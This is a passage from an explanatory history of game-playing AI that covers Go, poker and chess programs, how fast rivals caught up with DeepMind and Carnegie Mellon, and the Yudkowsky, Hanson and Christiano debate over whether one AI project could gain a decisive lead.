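Facebook returned to Go in early 2018 with ELF OpenGo, a rebuilt version of AlphaGo Zero. On 2 May it released the code and the trained weights. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) reported a 14–0 record against four professionals from the world's top 30. The program ran on a single GPU and took 50 seconds a move, while the professionals had unlimited time. The final record was 20–0, with five games against each player.

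ELF also beat Leela Zero 198–2. Facebook had first announced a score of 200–0, but replayed the games after finding that a fault in its setup had given Leela Zero less time than intended. In a longer series ELF won 980 games and lost 18, which corresponds to a lead of about 700 Elo points. Leela Zero's developers later trained their program partly on ELF's games, so its last networks, which were much stronger than ELF, depended in part on Facebook's computing power.

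The version that beat the professionals was a prototype, and Facebook had changed the code so often during its training that nobody could reproduce it. For *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a new version from scratch on 2,000 GPUs. It passed the best humans in nine days and ended up about 150 points stronger than the prototype. They describe it as "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size. They had to guess several settings that DeepMind's papers left out.

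KataGo then greatly reduced the computing power needed for such training. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained it for 19 days on about 27 GPUs, and it beat ELF's final version in 239 of 400 games, a lead of roughly 70 Elo points. Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, combined several improvements. One was to run a full search on only about a quarter of moves and a quick search on the rest, which produced more finished games for the same computing power. Another was to train the network to predict who would own each point on the board at the end. This gave the network more detailed feedback than a win or loss, because it showed which parts of the board the network had misjudged.

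The published hardware figures are incomplete, but the cost clearly fell. The table includes AlphaZero, a simplified successor to AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind also applied to chess.

| Program | Reported computing for training | Hardware used in play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 50 GPUs for four weeks, for the first policy network alone | 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | Several months, amount unpublished | 48 TPUs |
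| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days or 40 days, self-play hardware unpublished | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero, Go run | About 41 TPU-years | 4 TPUs |
| ELF OpenGo, 2019 version | About 74 GPU-years | 1 GPU |
| KataGo, 19-day run | About 1.4 GPU-years | 1 GPU |

TPU-years and GPU-years are not directly comparable because the chips differ in speed. But ELF and KataGo used the same type of GPU, and KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation. Small teams could soon do much of what only a large company could afford in 2018.

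### How long the followers took

Fine Art matched the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol about 11 months after that match, if its results from mid-February 2017 are good enough evidence. Its 90 percent win rate was at least as impressive as AlphaGo's 4–1 score, and five games are too few to establish AlphaGo's level precisely. But Fine Art played online, where games are usually faster than the two-hour-a-side games in Seoul, and fast games tend to favour machines. The January 2018 results remove most of this doubt, because Fine Art was then beating professionals who had a two-stone handicap. A cautious estimate is therefore 22 months, but something closer to a year is more likely. In May 2017, Hassabis said that Fine Art and DeepZenGo had reached around 9-dan level, according to the American Go E-Journal.

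Matching AlphaGo Zero took six and a half months from the publication of its paper if the ELF prototype of May 2018 counts. If only the retrained version counts, which Facebook AI Research (2019) released in February 2019, it took 16 months. Both figures are for the smaller version of Zero, which trained for three days. No published result shows when anyone matched the version that trained for 40 days.

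Counting from the paper also understates DeepMind's lead. AlphaGo Master already used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as Zero, though it began from human games. DeepMind therefore had most of the method by the end of 2016, when Master started playing online, and did not publish it until about ten months later. ELF appeared 16 months after Master's first games. The followers seem to have needed the paper more than time, since Facebook started its project in 2018 and within about four months had a program that could beat top professionals.

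### What AlphaGo's retirement left unknown

AlphaGo never played Fine Art, DeepZenGo or any of the programs that followed AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind turned down an invitation to the UEC Cup that Fine Art won, and it did not release AlphaGo's code or weights. The only outside programs in DeepMind's 2017 tournament were older ones, such as Crazy Stone and Pachi, so AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 does not show how far it was ahead of Fine Art or DeepZenGo.

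Games against people cannot show how close ELF came to AlphaGo Zero, because the best programs had become too strong for human opponents to test. ELF's 20–0 record against people makes a win rate below 86 percent unlikely, so it was probably at least 320 Elo points stronger than its opponents. But it would probably have scored 20–0 whether it was 700 points stronger or 1,500. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,400 points stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and nobody knows how much of that difference ELF had made up.

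Later programs have very probably passed AlphaGo Zero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's newer networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as long as the version that beat ELF. But DeepMind had stopped improving its Go programs. It had gained more than 1,000 points in the ten months between the Lee Sedol match and Master's online games, and rivals might have taken much longer to catch up if it had continued.

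## Poker: two winning programs within weeks, 2015 to 2019

Two university teams beat professionals at two-player poker within seven weeks of each other in the winter of 2016–17. No team held a long lead, even though few groups worked on poker. In Go, by comparison, Tencent needed about a year to match the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

Most of this research concerned two-player Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If neither player folds, the better five-card combination wins the pot. Limit hold'em has fixed bet sizes, while no-limit players can bet anything up to all their chips. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb), the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.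 Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizeable margin, and a player who always folds loses an average of 750 mbb per hand.

### Why hidden cards defeat ordinary tree search

Deep Blue and AlphaGo could score a position because both players saw the whole board. In poker, the value of a bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards. If a player bets only with the best cards, the opponent learns to fold.

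Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors, in which one player chooses first and hides the choice. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will pick each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so the program might always play rock. But the opponent could switch to always playing paper and win every time.

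Poker programs look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent if the players alternate seats. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much worse it does on average than an equilibrium strategy when each faces its toughest possible opponent.

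### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The standard way to approach an equilibrium is self-play based on regret. The regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing it in the rounds so far. Under a rule called regret matching, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret and ignores actions whose regret is zero or negative.

A version of rock-paper-scissors from *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows how this works. A win is worth one point, or two if either player chose scissors. At equilibrium, both players choose rock 40 percent of the time, paper 40 percent and scissors 20 percent. Suppose two copies of a program start at random and both use regret matching. They always play the same strategy as each other, so each earns zero on average,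 and an action's regret in a round is what it would have earned. The numbers below are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Probability of each action | What each would have earned | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | +0.33, −0.33, 0 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, +1, −2 | 0.33, 0.67, −2 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | −0.67, +0.33, +0.67 | −0.33, 1, −1.33 |

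In round 1, rock would tie with rock, lose one point to paper and win two from scissors, for an average of +0.33. Only rock has positive regret, so both copies play it in round 2. Paper would have beaten rock in that round, which raises paper's total regret to twice rock's, so in round 3 they play paper twice as often as rock. In round 4 they play only paper. The strategy keeps changing, but its average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium. After four rounds the average is 42 percent rock, 50 percent paper and 8 percent scissors.

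*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) extends this to games with many decisions. It keeps a regret total for every action at every decision point, and treats situations a player cannot tell apart as one decision point. It calculates each regret as if the player had tried to reach that point, and weights it by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead there. In two-player games of this kind, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. Four researchers from the University of Alberta's poker team published the method in 2007.

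### Limit hold'em, nearly solved

In 2015, Alberta's program Cepheus came so close to an equilibrium in two-player limit hold'em that no opponent could gain a meaningful advantage over it. Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, below the one mbb they chose as the threshold for calling the game "essentially weakly solved". Below that threshold, even a perfect opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not be confident of finishing ahead.

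The game has about 14 trillion decision points even after removing equivalent ones. Oskari Tammelin, a co-author with no university post, had devised a faster variant, CFR+. It resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that once looked bad can return as soon as it proves useful. In the toy game, this brings scissors back in round 4 instead of round 5. The calculation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

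### DeepStack and Libratus

No-limit hold'em has about 10^160 decision points, far too many for this approach. Earlier programs solved a simplified game in advance, one that grouped similar cards together and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they rounded the opponent's bets to the nearest size in that game. In 2015 one such program, Carnegie Mellon's Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb per hand.

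DeepStack, built at Alberta with two universities in Prague, worked out its strategy during play. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, call this continual re-solving. DeepStack kept two lists:

- how likely it was to hold each possible pair of private cards, given how it had bet so far
- how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible pair.

Each time it had to act, DeepStack used a form of CFR to find a strategy for the next part of the hand. The strategy had to keep the opponent's expected winnings from exceeding the listed amounts. DeepStack then chose one action from the strategy, discarded the rest and updated the lists.

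DeepStack usually calculated only to the end of the current betting round and used a neural network to estimate the value of the rest of the hand. The network took as input the pot, the shared cards and the probabilities of each player's private cards, and estimated the value of every possible two-card holding to each player. The team trained its main networks on 11 million randomly generated situations. DeepStack could solve each situation it faced in under five seconds on one graphics card.

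Carnegie Mellon's Libratus relied more on calculation in advance. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes its three parts. The first used CFR to compute a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game, which was detailed for the first two betting rounds and coarse for the last two. The second solved the rest of the hand in finer detail from the third round on, recalculating whenever the opponent made a bet it had not covered. Every night during the match, the third selected three bet sizes that the opponents often used and the blueprint lacked, and computed responses to them.

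| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Match dates | 7 November–12 December 2016 | 11–30 January 2017 |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | Four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Win rate, mbb per hand | 492, or 486 adjusted for luck | 147 |
| Statistical significance | More than 4 standard deviations above zero, or more than 20 adjusted for luck | p = 0.0002 |

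Luck is very unlikely to explain either result. If Libratus had been no better than its opponents, it would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so well.

### Were DeepStack's opponents too weak?

Brown and Sandholm objected that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game, and that its developers had never shown it beating the best earlier programs. In *Libratus* (2017), they called their own program the "first - and so far only" AI to defeat top professionals at this game.

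DeepStack's results support the first objection. Only 11 of the 33 players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and two of those 11 lost about 1,000 mbb per hand, more than they would have lost by folding every time. Only the top three won prizes, so players who fell behind had little reason to play carefully. But the four best finishers lost between 70 and 170 mbb per hand after the adjustment for luck, similar to what the specialists lost to Libratus. This comparison makes the four look better than they were, because choosing the best scores afterwards also selects for some good luck. DeepStack was therefore clearly better than most of the professionals it played, but its results do not show whether it would have beaten the specialists.

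The second objection later gained some support. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) reports that a rebuilt DeepStack lost by 63 ± 40 mbb per hand to Slumbot, a program that had won the annual computer competition. The rebuilt version may have been weaker than the original. An improved version, Supremus, beat Slumbot by 176 ± 44 mbb per hand, so DeepStack's general approach could produce a very strong program.

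Libratus had beaten the previous best program, Carnegie Mellon's own Baby Tartanian8, by 63 ± 28 mbb per hand. But DeepStack and Libratus never played each other, so their results do not show which was stronger or by how much. If DeepStack was as strong as Libratus, two teams reached that level within weeks of each other. Otherwise, the first program from another team to equal Libratus may have been Supremus, three and a half years later, though those two never played each other either.

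### What the two teams shared

Both teams built on the same published work. Libratus computed its blueprint with a form of Alberta's CFR, and it solved the later rounds by adapting a method that two of DeepStack's lead developers had helped publish in 2016. DeepStack grouped similar cards using a technique based on earlier work by Sandholm's group. Each team acknowledged that the other had independently found a way to re-solve the game during play.

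They had also tested their programs against each other for years in an annual computer poker competition, so a team could see how far behind it was. Alberta hosted the first one in 2006, with five teams (Littman and Zinkevich, *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*). Alberta's program Hyperborean won three gold medals in 2012 (IEEE Spectrum, *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*). By 2016 there were ten teams, and Baby Tartanian8 won one of the two no-limit categories and came third in the other (Spice, *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*).

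The two teams probably finished so close together mostly because they shared methods and a benchmark. Both could see that programs needed to calculate more during play, and had the published tools to attempt it. The leading teams also knew each other's work well, which may be why neither gained the long lead one might expect in a small field. Developers of AI weather models later succeeded within a short time of each other too.

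### Pluribus and the end of the race

Brown and Sandholm then took on six-player no-limit hold'em, the most popular form of poker. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing. If each player computes a different equilibrium, their combined strategies may also not form an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed simply to beat strong players.

The poker program Pluribus computed a blueprint strategy by self-play and improved on it with search during the game. With six players, it could not always search to the end of the hand, so it assumed that each player would choose among four strategies beyond the search limit: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. This pushed Pluribus towards strategies that would work well against all four. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one server and would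 have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands against a pool of 13 professionals, five at a time. It won 48 mbb per hand after an adjustment for luck, with a standard error of 25. The published p-value of 0.028 is from a one-sided test (for a win only). A two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold, so this match alone is modest evidence. In a separate experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won by 32 mbb per hand (p = 0.014). Together, the results are fairly strong evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents, though much less decisive than Libratus's win.

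In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown said the team would "close the books on poker now". The annual competition had already ended in 2018. Brown and Sandholm published outlines of their algorithms but withheld the code, because people play poker for money. In *OpenHoldem* (2020), Li, Xu and colleagues complained that newcomers had no standard benchmark, and released four strong programs and an online testing platform.

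Other developers have since built strong two-player programs. *DecisionHoldem* (2022) came with open code and beat Slumbot and an outside reproduction of DeepStack. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial program, GTO Wizard AI, beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb per hand in 2022. The paper also reports tests of general language models against GTO Wizard AI. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.3, lost by 160 mbb per hand, while GPT-4 lost by 1,362.

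No other team has openly matched Pluribus at the six-player game in more than seven years. GTO Wizard AI can play games with more than two players, but its published tests cover only two-player games. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) tested programs in games with three to six players, but only against a simple rule-based opponent. The lack of a public equal is weak evidence of a technical lead. Pluribus's method is public and its computing was cheap, but a convincing test requires paying professionals to play thousands of hands. Anyone who has built a stronger program can also make money from it without publishing the result.

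## The dispute over what AlphaGo Zero showed, 2017 to 2021

AlphaGo Zero became evidence in an older argument about whether a single AI project could outpace the rest of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it could, while the economist Robin Hanson thought this very unlikely. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, defended a view close to Hanson's and estimated how far ahead of the trend DeepMind had been.

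### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in blog posts in 2008 and debated in person in 2011. Both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster than it does now. Yudkowsky expected the growth to begin in one place. An AI would improve its own design, the improved version would find further improvements, and within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" the AI would be far more capable than anything else. He called this "FOOM". Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, with no single project able to do all the work.

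*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, breaks the dispute into narrower disagreements. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights, which a large community accumulates. Yudkowsky also thought projects with different designs could not easily use one another's improvements, so a leader's gains would stay with the leader. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in earlier technologies, which would make improvements easy to share. He also thought a new AI would depend heavily on knowledge people had already built up, while Yudkowsky thought the right design could do without much of it.

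### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's new program favoured his side. The argument has four premises:

1. If Hanson was right, no single laboratory should pull far ahead, because fitting AI to a new field takes many components that different companies develop and sell to one another.
2. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. It used one neural network and no hand-written Go features.
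3. It discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and it played better than the versions that had used human games. On Hanson's view, the need for such knowledge should have slowed it down.
4. Go programs went from never having seriously threatened a professional to being far better than any human in two years, although no program was rewriting its own code.

Yudkowsky concluded that capabilities can grow quickly in one place even without self-improvement, so general AI might do the same. He treated AlphaGo Zero as one piece of evidence and admitted he had not foreseen it. He had also lost money betting against the pace of DeepMind's progress.

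The third premise is right about Go. But Go's fixed rules let a program create as much practice material as it needs, which is impossible in most of the economy. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that people had needed centuries to learn the game under the same rules.

The second premise understates how much DeepMind took from others. The newer type of network layer that added over 600 Elo points was the residual layer, which researchers at Microsoft had published in 2015 for recognising images. Monte Carlo tree search came from earlier Go programmers. AlphaGo Zero was simple partly because other people had already developed and shared its components, as Hanson would have expected.

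The two years in the fourth premise cover only the last part of Go programs' improvement. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) finds that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. Progress was very fast at the end, but DeepMind started from programs that already played like strong amateurs.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that the dispute was about whether one system could overtake the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as wide as the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition, but Hanson saw no reason to think it was the last tool anyone would need.

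Hanson's second point was that programmers usually solve harder problems by combining many simple tools, and that most of the difficulty lies in managing the combination. In such a system, he argued, many details matter more than a better overall design. He accepted that a team could race ahead if a few simple tools were enough for nearly every task and the team found the last of them before anyone else. He doubted this, but granted that neither view was easy to disprove.

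Some readers thought Hanson gave AlphaGo Zero too little weight. Earlier game programs had combined many specialised parts, and DeepMind had improved performance by removing parts. If that happened repeatedly, in increasingly broad systems, Hanson's view would be hard to defend. One of his defenders agreed that a long record of systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would change their mind, but said that a single case showed little.

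The large language models that followed provide better but mixed evidence on this point. A single network design now handles text, images and computer code, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so accumulated human knowledge turned out to matter as much as Hanson said, at least for the first general systems.

### Whether others could build AlphaGo Zero

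Yudkowsky's first premise is relevant only if DeepMind was far ahead of other laboratories, not just of earlier programs. He suggested that if nobody else could readily build AlphaGo Zero, it might be because Google's TPU chips were not generally available or because DeepMind had rare expertise in making existing ideas work.

Using ordinary GPUs, Facebook's ELF OpenGo and then KataGo soon surpassed the best human players, even though DeepMind's papers had left out some of the settings.

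These programs show that others could copy AlphaGo Zero by working from DeepMind's published method. They do not fully rebut Yudkowsky's argument, because it is unknown whether a rival could have invented the method independently soon afterwards.

### Christiano's estimate of the lead over trend

Christiano and Yudkowsky took up the argument in a series of online conversations in September 2021. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy gradually enough for world output to double over four years before it ever doubled in one. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano gave a faster transition about a one in three chance.

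Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo as a sudden break in a trend. In a conversation that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published that year, Christiano tried to measure the break:

1. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 Elo points above the best programs of 2012. (Christiano called it AlphaZero, but took the figure from the AlphaGo Zero paper.)
2. Go programs had previously improved by about 200 points a year, so 3,200 points equals 16 years of progress.
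3. Only five years had passed, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of schedule.
4. At least two of those years came from the more powerful hardware it used during games.
5. Ratings from games between versions of the same program exaggerate the differences at the top. Allowing for this as well, the lead came to between seven and nine years.

In a note added later, Christiano gave a best guess of about ten years, without a new calculation. Two and a half hours before the Elo estimate, he had used handicap stones to estimate five or six years. The true figure is very uncertain, though every version of the estimate gives a lead of at least five years.

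The same method can show when the lead opened. The table applies Christiano's rate to DeepMind's ratings for each version, before any deductions.

| Version | Year | Elo points above the 2012 programs | Years of progress at 200 points a year | Years since 2012 | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 2015 | 1,160 | 6 | 3 | 3 years |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | 1,750 | 9 | 4 | 5 years |
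| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | 2,870 | 14 | 5 | 9 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 3,200 | 16 | 5 | 11 years |

On these figures, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about five years early, and more than half of the final lead opened after that match. The later rows are the least reliable because they depend most on games between DeepMind's own programs.

Christiano's deduction of two years for hardware is equivalent to 400 points. *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) discusses a graph of AlphaGo's rating at different amounts of hardware, in which exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear growth in Elo. Gaining 3,200 points through faster machines alone would therefore have been very expensive. But Christiano's deduction covers only the hardware AlphaGo Zero used while playing. DeepMind also used far more computing power for training than earlier Go programmers could, and the ten-year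 lead includes any gains from that.

The ten years measure a lead over the trend. Rivals needed much less time to catch up. Christiano blurred this distinction in the first estimate, which described DeepMind as five years "ahead of the nearest competition".

### Yudkowsky's objections to the measures

Yudkowsky distrusted the first estimate because it counted in handicap stones. He asked how a graph of chess progress would look if it measured the number of pawns a program could give away. He worried that someone looking back could try different measures until one made AlphaGo seem predictable. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 had played at 5 dan, since they might have earned that rank in fast games. If they were weaker than their rank suggested, DeepMind's improvement over them was larger than estimated.

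Christiano replied that a "stone" meant a fixed number of Elo points and that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before anyone had heard of AlphaGo. This answers the charge that the graph was chosen with hindsight, but leaves open which rate of progress to use. At 150 Elo points a year, AlphaGo Zero would have been about 16 years ahead before deductions, and at 250 about eight. The rank of the best programs on the KGS server hardly changed between 2011 and 2015, so a trend based only on those years would make the lead even longer.

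In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play within four years. He was off by only a year. At Christiano's rate, a program as strong as AlphaGo Lee would have arrived around the end of 2020. Two reasonable trend lines for the same game disagreed by more than five years, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that people can usually find a line that fits.

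In the first of their conversations, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that Elo ratings become doubtful at the top of the scale. Yudkowsky wondered whether ratings far above human level, based on a handful of programs, still measured the same thing. Christiano called the measurement "extremely problematic" at that level.

Yudkowsky's evidence that AlphaGo had surprised people was partly wrong. He recalled that skilled forecasters had given it a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol, but on the day before the match, the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus put the chance at 65 and 64 percent. The error matters little because both forecasts came after news of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, which Yudkowsky said had been the greater surprise.

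### Why crowded fields might progress smoothly

Christiano accepted that DeepMind had made a big jump but denied that general AI would progress in the same way. He attributed the jump to how few people had tried to build strong Go programs. One programmer had written most of Zen, one of the two best programs before AlphaGo. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano used "pull an AlphaGo" to describe what happens when a large laboratory takes over from an individual programmer. The laboratory can quickly make improvements that nobody had the time or money to try.

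When many well-funded people work in a field, someone finds the easy improvements early, so any one new idea adds little. Christiano expected companies to invest hundreds of billions of dollars or more in AI before it became powerful enough to transform the world. By then, no project could get ten years ahead of the others as cheaply as DeepMind had in Go.

Christiano's argument fits Go before 2016 well, since DeepMind put far more effort into the game than any earlier team had. The following period is harder to interpret, because DeepMind's lead over the trend kept growing even though Tencent was at work from early 2016. Christiano could answer that a newly funded field still has many easy gains left. That is plausible, but it weakens the argument's predictions unless one can say how long those gains should last.

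Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance in AI might come from a neglected part of the field. In November 2021 he gave the example of EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from far less experience than earlier programs. By one estimate, it needed a quarter as much as a version of DeepMind's MuZero. Christiano replied that earlier programs had already cut the requirement by a factor of two to four each year, so another factor of four was not shocking. He added that DeepMind did not seem to have tried hard on that test. If it had, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 percent chance of making such a large gain.

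Yudkowsky answered that developers might neglect the crucial line of research in the same way. AI as a whole could attract a lot of money while few people worked on the part that turned out to matter.

### Where a field begins and ends

A reader of these exchanges generalized the objection, arguing that whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight, counting balloons and airships. After a surprise, defenders of the crowded-field argument can always say that the winner's particular approach was uncrowded.

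AlphaGo has the same ambiguity. Go programming was a small field, but by 2015 many well-funded teams were working on neural networks. Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo contained little new AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go. The large 2016 jump in a graph of Go programs might not appear at all in a graph of progress in neural networks.

Christiano replied that the objection applies equally to solar panels, rockets or semiconductors. If neglected approaches often overtook established ones without warning, the history of technology should be full of such cases, but he thought they accounted for only a small share of progress.

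He also said that a winning new approach usually starts out worse than the old one but improves faster. In a small field, nobody notices until it has overtaken the old approach. In an important field, investors notice earlier and rivals join in, so outsiders can see the new approach catching up. Christiano allowed one exception, for large private projects that work for years before announcing anything.

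Another reader suggested that the boundary matters less than it seems. Progress will be jumpier in a narrow field than in a broad one, where the jumps in different parts average out. The original critic replied that the average can hide what matters most. The Manhattan Project may have been a modest part of military technology, but the bomb it produced had an enormous effect.

The critic also questioned whether crowding causes smooth progress. Many people will join a field that offers many small, profitable improvements, but few can contribute to one that needs a single difficult insight. Crowded fields could therefore progress smoothly because of the kind of problem they work on, in which case adding people to a different kind of problem would not remove the jumps. Christiano's historical cases do not easily show which explanation is right, so his argument is more useful for estimating how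 often large jumps happen than for ruling one out.

### Attempts to score the debaters

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's statements from 2008 to 2013 with the state of AI after the release of GPT-4, and judges Hanson slightly more accurate overall. Yudkowsky was right that AI would make progress before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer. He was also right to dismiss Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world by hand, which Hanson had thought promising.

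The review favors Hanson on the questions most relevant to the dispute over leads. Most developers now use the same basic network design, the transformer, so an improvement in one project can help many others. Computing power has also mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's.

A commenter on the review divided the credit differently, giving the clear advantage to Yudkowsky on general designs and on how soon powerful AI might arrive, and to Hanson on the importance of computing power, large investments and selling AI to the public. The commenter also disputed one of Hanson's points, because developers usually train a new model from scratch instead of transferring what an old one has learned.

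Christiano and Yudkowsky are harder to score, because Yudkowsky made few definite predictions about the years before AI becomes extremely powerful. Christiano made more, among them a correct prediction that investment in AI would rise rapidly. But he also expected Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to lose ground as more money entered its market. Over the next four years, Nvidia's profit margins grew instead, and its shares rose much faster than those of TSMC, the chip manufacturer Christiano had proposed as a comparison. The two men's clearest contest was over when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky's forecast did better.

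## Chess: AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish, 2017 to 2026

In December 2017 DeepMind applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess. Programmers had been improving chess engines for decades, and the best engines were already far stronger than any human. If Christiano was right about crowded fields, a newcomer's lead in chess should have been smaller than AlphaGo's lead in Go.

DeepMind's AlphaZero played Stockfish, an open-source program that anyone can help develop. Stockfish had won the 2016 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading contest for chess programs. Like Deep Blue, Stockfish used alpha-beta search and a hand-written formula for scoring positions.

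AlphaZero used almost the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero. Because chess games can end in a draw, its network predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning. DeepMind also stopped using rotated and reflected positions as extra training data, since pawns move only forward. Training took nine hours, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four. But DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games, which would have taken a single TPU about five years.

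### Two matches against Stockfish

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reported a 100-game match. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reported a 1,000-game match under different conditions.

| | 2017 paper | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
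| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB hash table | 44 processor cores, 32 GB hash table |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

Rearranging the Elo formula converts a score, S, into a rating difference:

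difference = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

In the 2018 paper, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and drew 839, scoring 155 + 419.5 = 574.5 points, so S is 0.5745. Dividing S by 1 − S, or 0.4255, gives 1.35. The base-10 logarithm of 1.35 is about 0.130, and multiplying that by 400 gives AlphaZero a lead of about 52 Elo points. The same calculation gives a lead of 100 Elo points for the 2017 match.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought the 2017 result was "not particularly meaningful", as Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, reported. Romstad had several complaints:

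- At a fixed minute per move, Stockfish could not save time for critical positions, a skill its developers had worked hard on.
- The hash table, which stores positions the program has already analysed, was far too small for the number of threads.
- Stockfish's developers had never properly tested it with so many threads.
- The version was a year old.

Romstad expected more draws under normal conditions.

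The 2018 match addressed most of these complaints. Stockfish could manage its own time, and it had the same number of cores as in the TCEC and a hash table 32 times larger than before. The main match still used the old version of Stockfish, but DeepMind also tested the newest one as of January 2018. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, reported nearly identical results against both. AlphaZero also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book, a store of prepared first moves.

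Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 percent, while AlphaZero's rating lead roughly halved. The better conditions probably explain part of this change, though DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero. AlphaZero still won 155 games and lost only six, a margin that luck cannot explain.

The hardware remained hard to compare. Romstad had objected that AlphaZro ran on chips that nobody could buy. Silver and colleagues replied that one of these TPUs ran a network roughly as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card. AlphaZero therefore had the equivalent of about four such cards, which Stockfish could not have used. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish outscored AlphaZero only when it had 30 times as much.

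### How large the lead was

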